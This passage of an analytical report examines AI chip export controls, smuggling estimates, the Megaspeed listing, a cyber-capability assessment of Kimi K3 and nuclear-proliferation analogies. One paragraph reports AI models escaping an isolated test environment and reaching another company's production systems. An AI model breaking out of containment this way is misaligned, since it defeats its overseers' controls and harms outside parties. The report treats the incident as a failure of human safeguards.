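| Electricity meter | Whether consumption fits the declared number | Very little |
| Signal delay | The farthest a chip can be from a server | Nothing |
| Operation counter on the chip | How much computing they did | The rough size of a training run |

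Usage data and operation counters could still support a safety condition indirectly. If Fortress had declared no new model but its chips had just performed 10²⁶ operations, an assessor would know to ask what it had trained.

A developer can keep good records of its chips and still fail seriously in handling its models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped what it believed was an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the human decisions to reduce the models' safeguards and to rely on inadequate isolation, neither of which would appear in even a perfect chip registry.

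### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was still a bill in early December 2026, but its chances were good. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century.

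*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version lets Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, and a buyer who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips for the day. Commerce could provide for surprise visits in its own rules, since the quoted wording doesn't forbid them.

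It would now be hard to claim that the basic idea of tracking chips doesn't work, though it is still unclear whether it works against someone determined to defeat it. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster admits that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The company has since announced that it will require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for government audits.

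A second bill would pay people to report smuggling. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in May 2026, sending it to the House. Informants could receive 10% to 30% of any fine their information led to. These rewards may be the most useful model here for a safety condition. A developer's employees know whether it skipped its tests. If the export licence required those tests, skipping them could become an export violation, and employees would have a reason to report it.

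### How many chips are smuggled

Every estimate of AI chip smuggling depends on the part of the trade that someone has noticed. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a later CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is more than ten times the bottom, so the size of the trade remains very uncertain.

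The Financial Times drew instead on sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $25,000 to $50,000 a chip, that is 20,000 to 40,000 chips, or 80,000 to 160,000 over a year if the pace held. This agrees with the central estimate, which is encouraging, but the match could be luck because the periods differ and the price is a guess.

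In May 2026 the office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cited reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. Together, these total at least $800 million, or 16,000 to 32,000 chips at the same prices. This figure is a minimum for the identified networks and has no time period attached, so it can't show whether smuggling has grown.

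Court cases give firmer numbers for individual schemes, although most of those numbers are still allegations.

- **Super Micro, March 2026.** Prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker, including a co-founder, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of its servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The same rough prices would make that 50,000 to 100,000 chips. No court had convicted them when BIS published its annual report, which nonetheless calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.
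- **H100s and H200s, December 2025.** Prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a scheme to export at least $160 million of these chips using straw buyers, false paperwork and new labels. Gamereactor's *US accuses two Chinese men of smuggling Nvidia chips* reports that another participant had pleaded guilty in October. His plea settles his own part in the scheme but not theirs. President Trump announced that the US would allow H200 sales to China just as the charges became public.

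If prosecutors prove the Super Micro charges, they will have shown that a single conspiracy smuggled an amount equal to a large fraction of Grunewald and Fist's estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Their lower figures would then be hard to believe, unless the scheme ran mostly after 2024.

Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House select committee concluded that DeepSeek had developed its model with restricted Nvidia chips. No court has tested the committee's evidence, so its conclusion carries less weight than a conviction.

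### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how long the government can take to act on a suspicion. According to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials in June, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months later.

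Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the government's published reason for the listing is a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users. That risk is enough for a listing, but it isn't a finding that Megaspeed diverted any chips. The Justice Department had announced no charges from its criminal investigation by the time of the listing. Senator Maria Cantwell accuses Commerce of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, while Commerce and Justice point to the work their investigators had done. Both can be right, since an investigation can be active for two years while the company remains free to buy from anyone except Nvidia.

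There is also a dispute about whether the listing has any effect. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that BIS had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to many foreign-made goods. Because most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, he argues that the listing has essentially no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already brings advanced AI chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are made. The listing therefore applies to those chips and adds a presumption of denial.

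Tom's Hardware makes the stronger case on advanced chips. McGuire's point still holds for some weaker foreign-made chips and networking equipment, which Megaspeed may be able to keep buying. Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise data centres not to provide space or services to any of the seven listed companies. That advice may hurt Megaspeed more than the listing itself would under either reading, because it could affect chips the company already has.

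### What a refused developer can still get

The effect of refusal is hard to measure partly because the United States has seldom refused Chinese developers completely. Licensing data released by a House committee show that the Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Beijing held many of these chips back, so fewer were delivered than approved. But the approved total is large enough to include the 600,000 H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong.

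Even companies on the Entity List bought a good deal. BIS says that the previous administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, mostly for the telecoms and chip company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. Anyone who treats Huawei and SMIC as "denied" from the date they were listed is therefore measuring a much milder policy than the word suggests.

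Renting chips overseas has been another way for Chinese companies to use them. Cantwell's letter cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. Chinese companies could do this lawfully for most of this period. The November 2026 limits now restrict large rentals, but it is too early to tell their effect.

Domestic chips were a poor replacement in 2025. Kessler told a House subcommittee that June that Huawei, China's leading supplier, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. BIS had an interest in a low figure because it would make the controls look effective. If the figure is accurate, Washington later approved more than four times as many chips in six months as Huawei could make in a year.

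Finally, a developer without enough chips to train a large model can adapt an open-weight model instead. The weights are free to download, and adapting a model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. A growing share of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### The assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the best-documented example of what a Chinese developer can build under these conditions. The joint British and American assessment of July 2026 compared K3's cyber capabilities with those of other models, and Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results.

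The main test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for the previous best open-weight model. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

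The evaluators also tested the model on a simulated company network, where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result on the simulated network | Kimi K3 | Leading American closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

With only ten attempts, one success is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, and six successes with a rate from about 26% to 88%. The gap in average steps is more informative, and it is in the same direction as the V8 results. The evaluators had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer could do less with them.

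Supporters of the controls can cite the result of zero out of 41, while critics can note that an open-weight model from China can now sometimes break into a weakly defended network from start to finish. Neither result isolates the effect of chips. Moonshot may have had fewer chips than its American rivals, or it may have had less experience with cyber tasks or put less effort into them, and a test of the finished model can't distinguish between these explanations.

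### What nuclear restrictions did

Nuclear suppliers have been refusing customers for much longer, and political scientists have measured some of the effects.

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) compared nuclear weapons projects by starting date. All seven projects launched before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched later, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years. Export controls tightened after India's 1974 test and may have caused the slowdown, but Hymans attributes it mostly to bad management, because the later projects tended to belong to governments that interfered with their own scientists. A before-and-after comparison of 17 projects can't establish which explanation is right.

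Kemp (2014) is more sceptical of supply controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. He studied the history of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in 20 countries and found that small teams with modest resources had often built them without foreign help. He argues that denying countries the technology mostly stops those that aren't trying very hard. But these centrifuges use decades-old engineering, while a leading AI chip requires some of the most difficult manufacturing in the world, so self-sufficiency in chips takes much longer.

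Supply also seems to have mattered. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to begin weapons programmes, especially if they faced a security threat. This suggests that withholding help makes weapons programmes less tempting, although governments that already wanted a bomb might have sought more agreements.

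In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) finds that American sanctions since the late 1970s have rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way but have deterred states that depend on the United States from starting one. These successes are easy to overlook because states that never start a programme don't appear on lists of sanctioned states. Sanctions are harsher than a refused licence, so the comparison with chips is loose, but it suggests that a threat to withhold chips would influence a new developer in a friendly country more than an established one in China.

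India's case fits both sides of the argument. India built reactors of its own design during the 34 years when suppliers largely refused it nuclear trade, but it was still short of uranium when that trade resumed. None of these four studies measured whether a country denied supplies ran its reactors more safely.

### Buying time or hastening substitutes

The case for denial rests on how fast AI is changing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reported in March 2026 that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it. At that rate, an 18-month delay would leave a developer with a harmless model instead of a useful weapon, and defenders could use the time to repair their systems. The AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence bill, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell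 chips, one generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang and some officials argued for the H200 sales on the grounds that a ban speeds up Chinese chip design. In their view, a ban gives Huawei guaranteed buyers and its engineers practice, and Washington eventually loses its leverage over everyone involved. A ban could both delay Chinese models and speed up Chinese chip design. Suppose, with invented dates, that it delays the models by 18 months but brings China's self-sufficiency in chips forward from 2036 to 2032. The United States would gain 18 months of lead and lose four years of leverage, and whether that was worthwhile would depend on what it did with the 18 months.

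China's government now seems to want domestic substitutes whatever Washington decides about a particular order, although earlier refusals probably made it more determined. It had been subsidising the country's chip industry for years before the controls of October 2022. In 2026, after Washington had approved the H200, many Chinese companies wanted to buy it, but Beijing held up the deliveries. This counts against the simplest version of the substitution argument, in which refusals drive Chinese companies to domestic chips and approvals bring them back.

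A ban on chips creates demand for Chinese replacements, but a ban on chipmaking equipment makes those replacements harder to produce. The Match Act, also in the defence bill, would tighten the equipment controls. The Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China, and BIS complains in its annual report that allies' equipment controls don't match its own. The United States has therefore been encouraging substitutes more than a fully coordinated policy would.

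Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two claims:

- Output and quality of Chinese AI chips after each change in the rules, compared with the trend before it. A jump after a tightening would support the substitution argument, particularly if growth slowed again after a relaxation.
- The chips on which Chinese developers actually trained their leading models. If the best ones still depend on Nvidia hardware, substitutes have not yet replaced it.
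- The fortunes of listed developers and similar unlisted ones. Zhipu, listed in January 2025, would be a natural case, but only if researchers knew how much computing power each company really had.
- The gap between Chinese and American models on the same tests over several years. Denial that buys time should widen the gap or at least keep it open.

Developers and governments keep most of these data secret. Smuggling and renting also make every comparison less reliable, since a company recorded as refused may have had plenty of chips.

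### Slower development and safer conduct

Nearly all of this evidence is about capability. A developer with fewer chips may build a weaker model, which may do less harm, but the developer can be just as careless as before. Kimi K3 is somewhat behind the best American models, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, as one would expect if its developer doesn't limit cyber misuse very well.

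In its release notes, Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to set explicit limits. This disclosure is useful, and Moonshot made it without having signed the EU code. However, there is no sign that export controls caused it, and there is no comparable record of how the company behaves with unlimited chips.

Refusing to supply chips might even make a developer's conduct worse. Safety tests use computing power, so a developer short of chips could cut those tests first. A developer without enough chips to serve millions of customers also has a reason to publish its model's weights and let customers supply the hardware, but then it can't monitor users or withdraw the model. This is speculation, and companies also publish weights to attract users and win prestige. Researchers could check whether developers release more open-weight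 models, with fewer published safety tests, when chips for running models become scarce.
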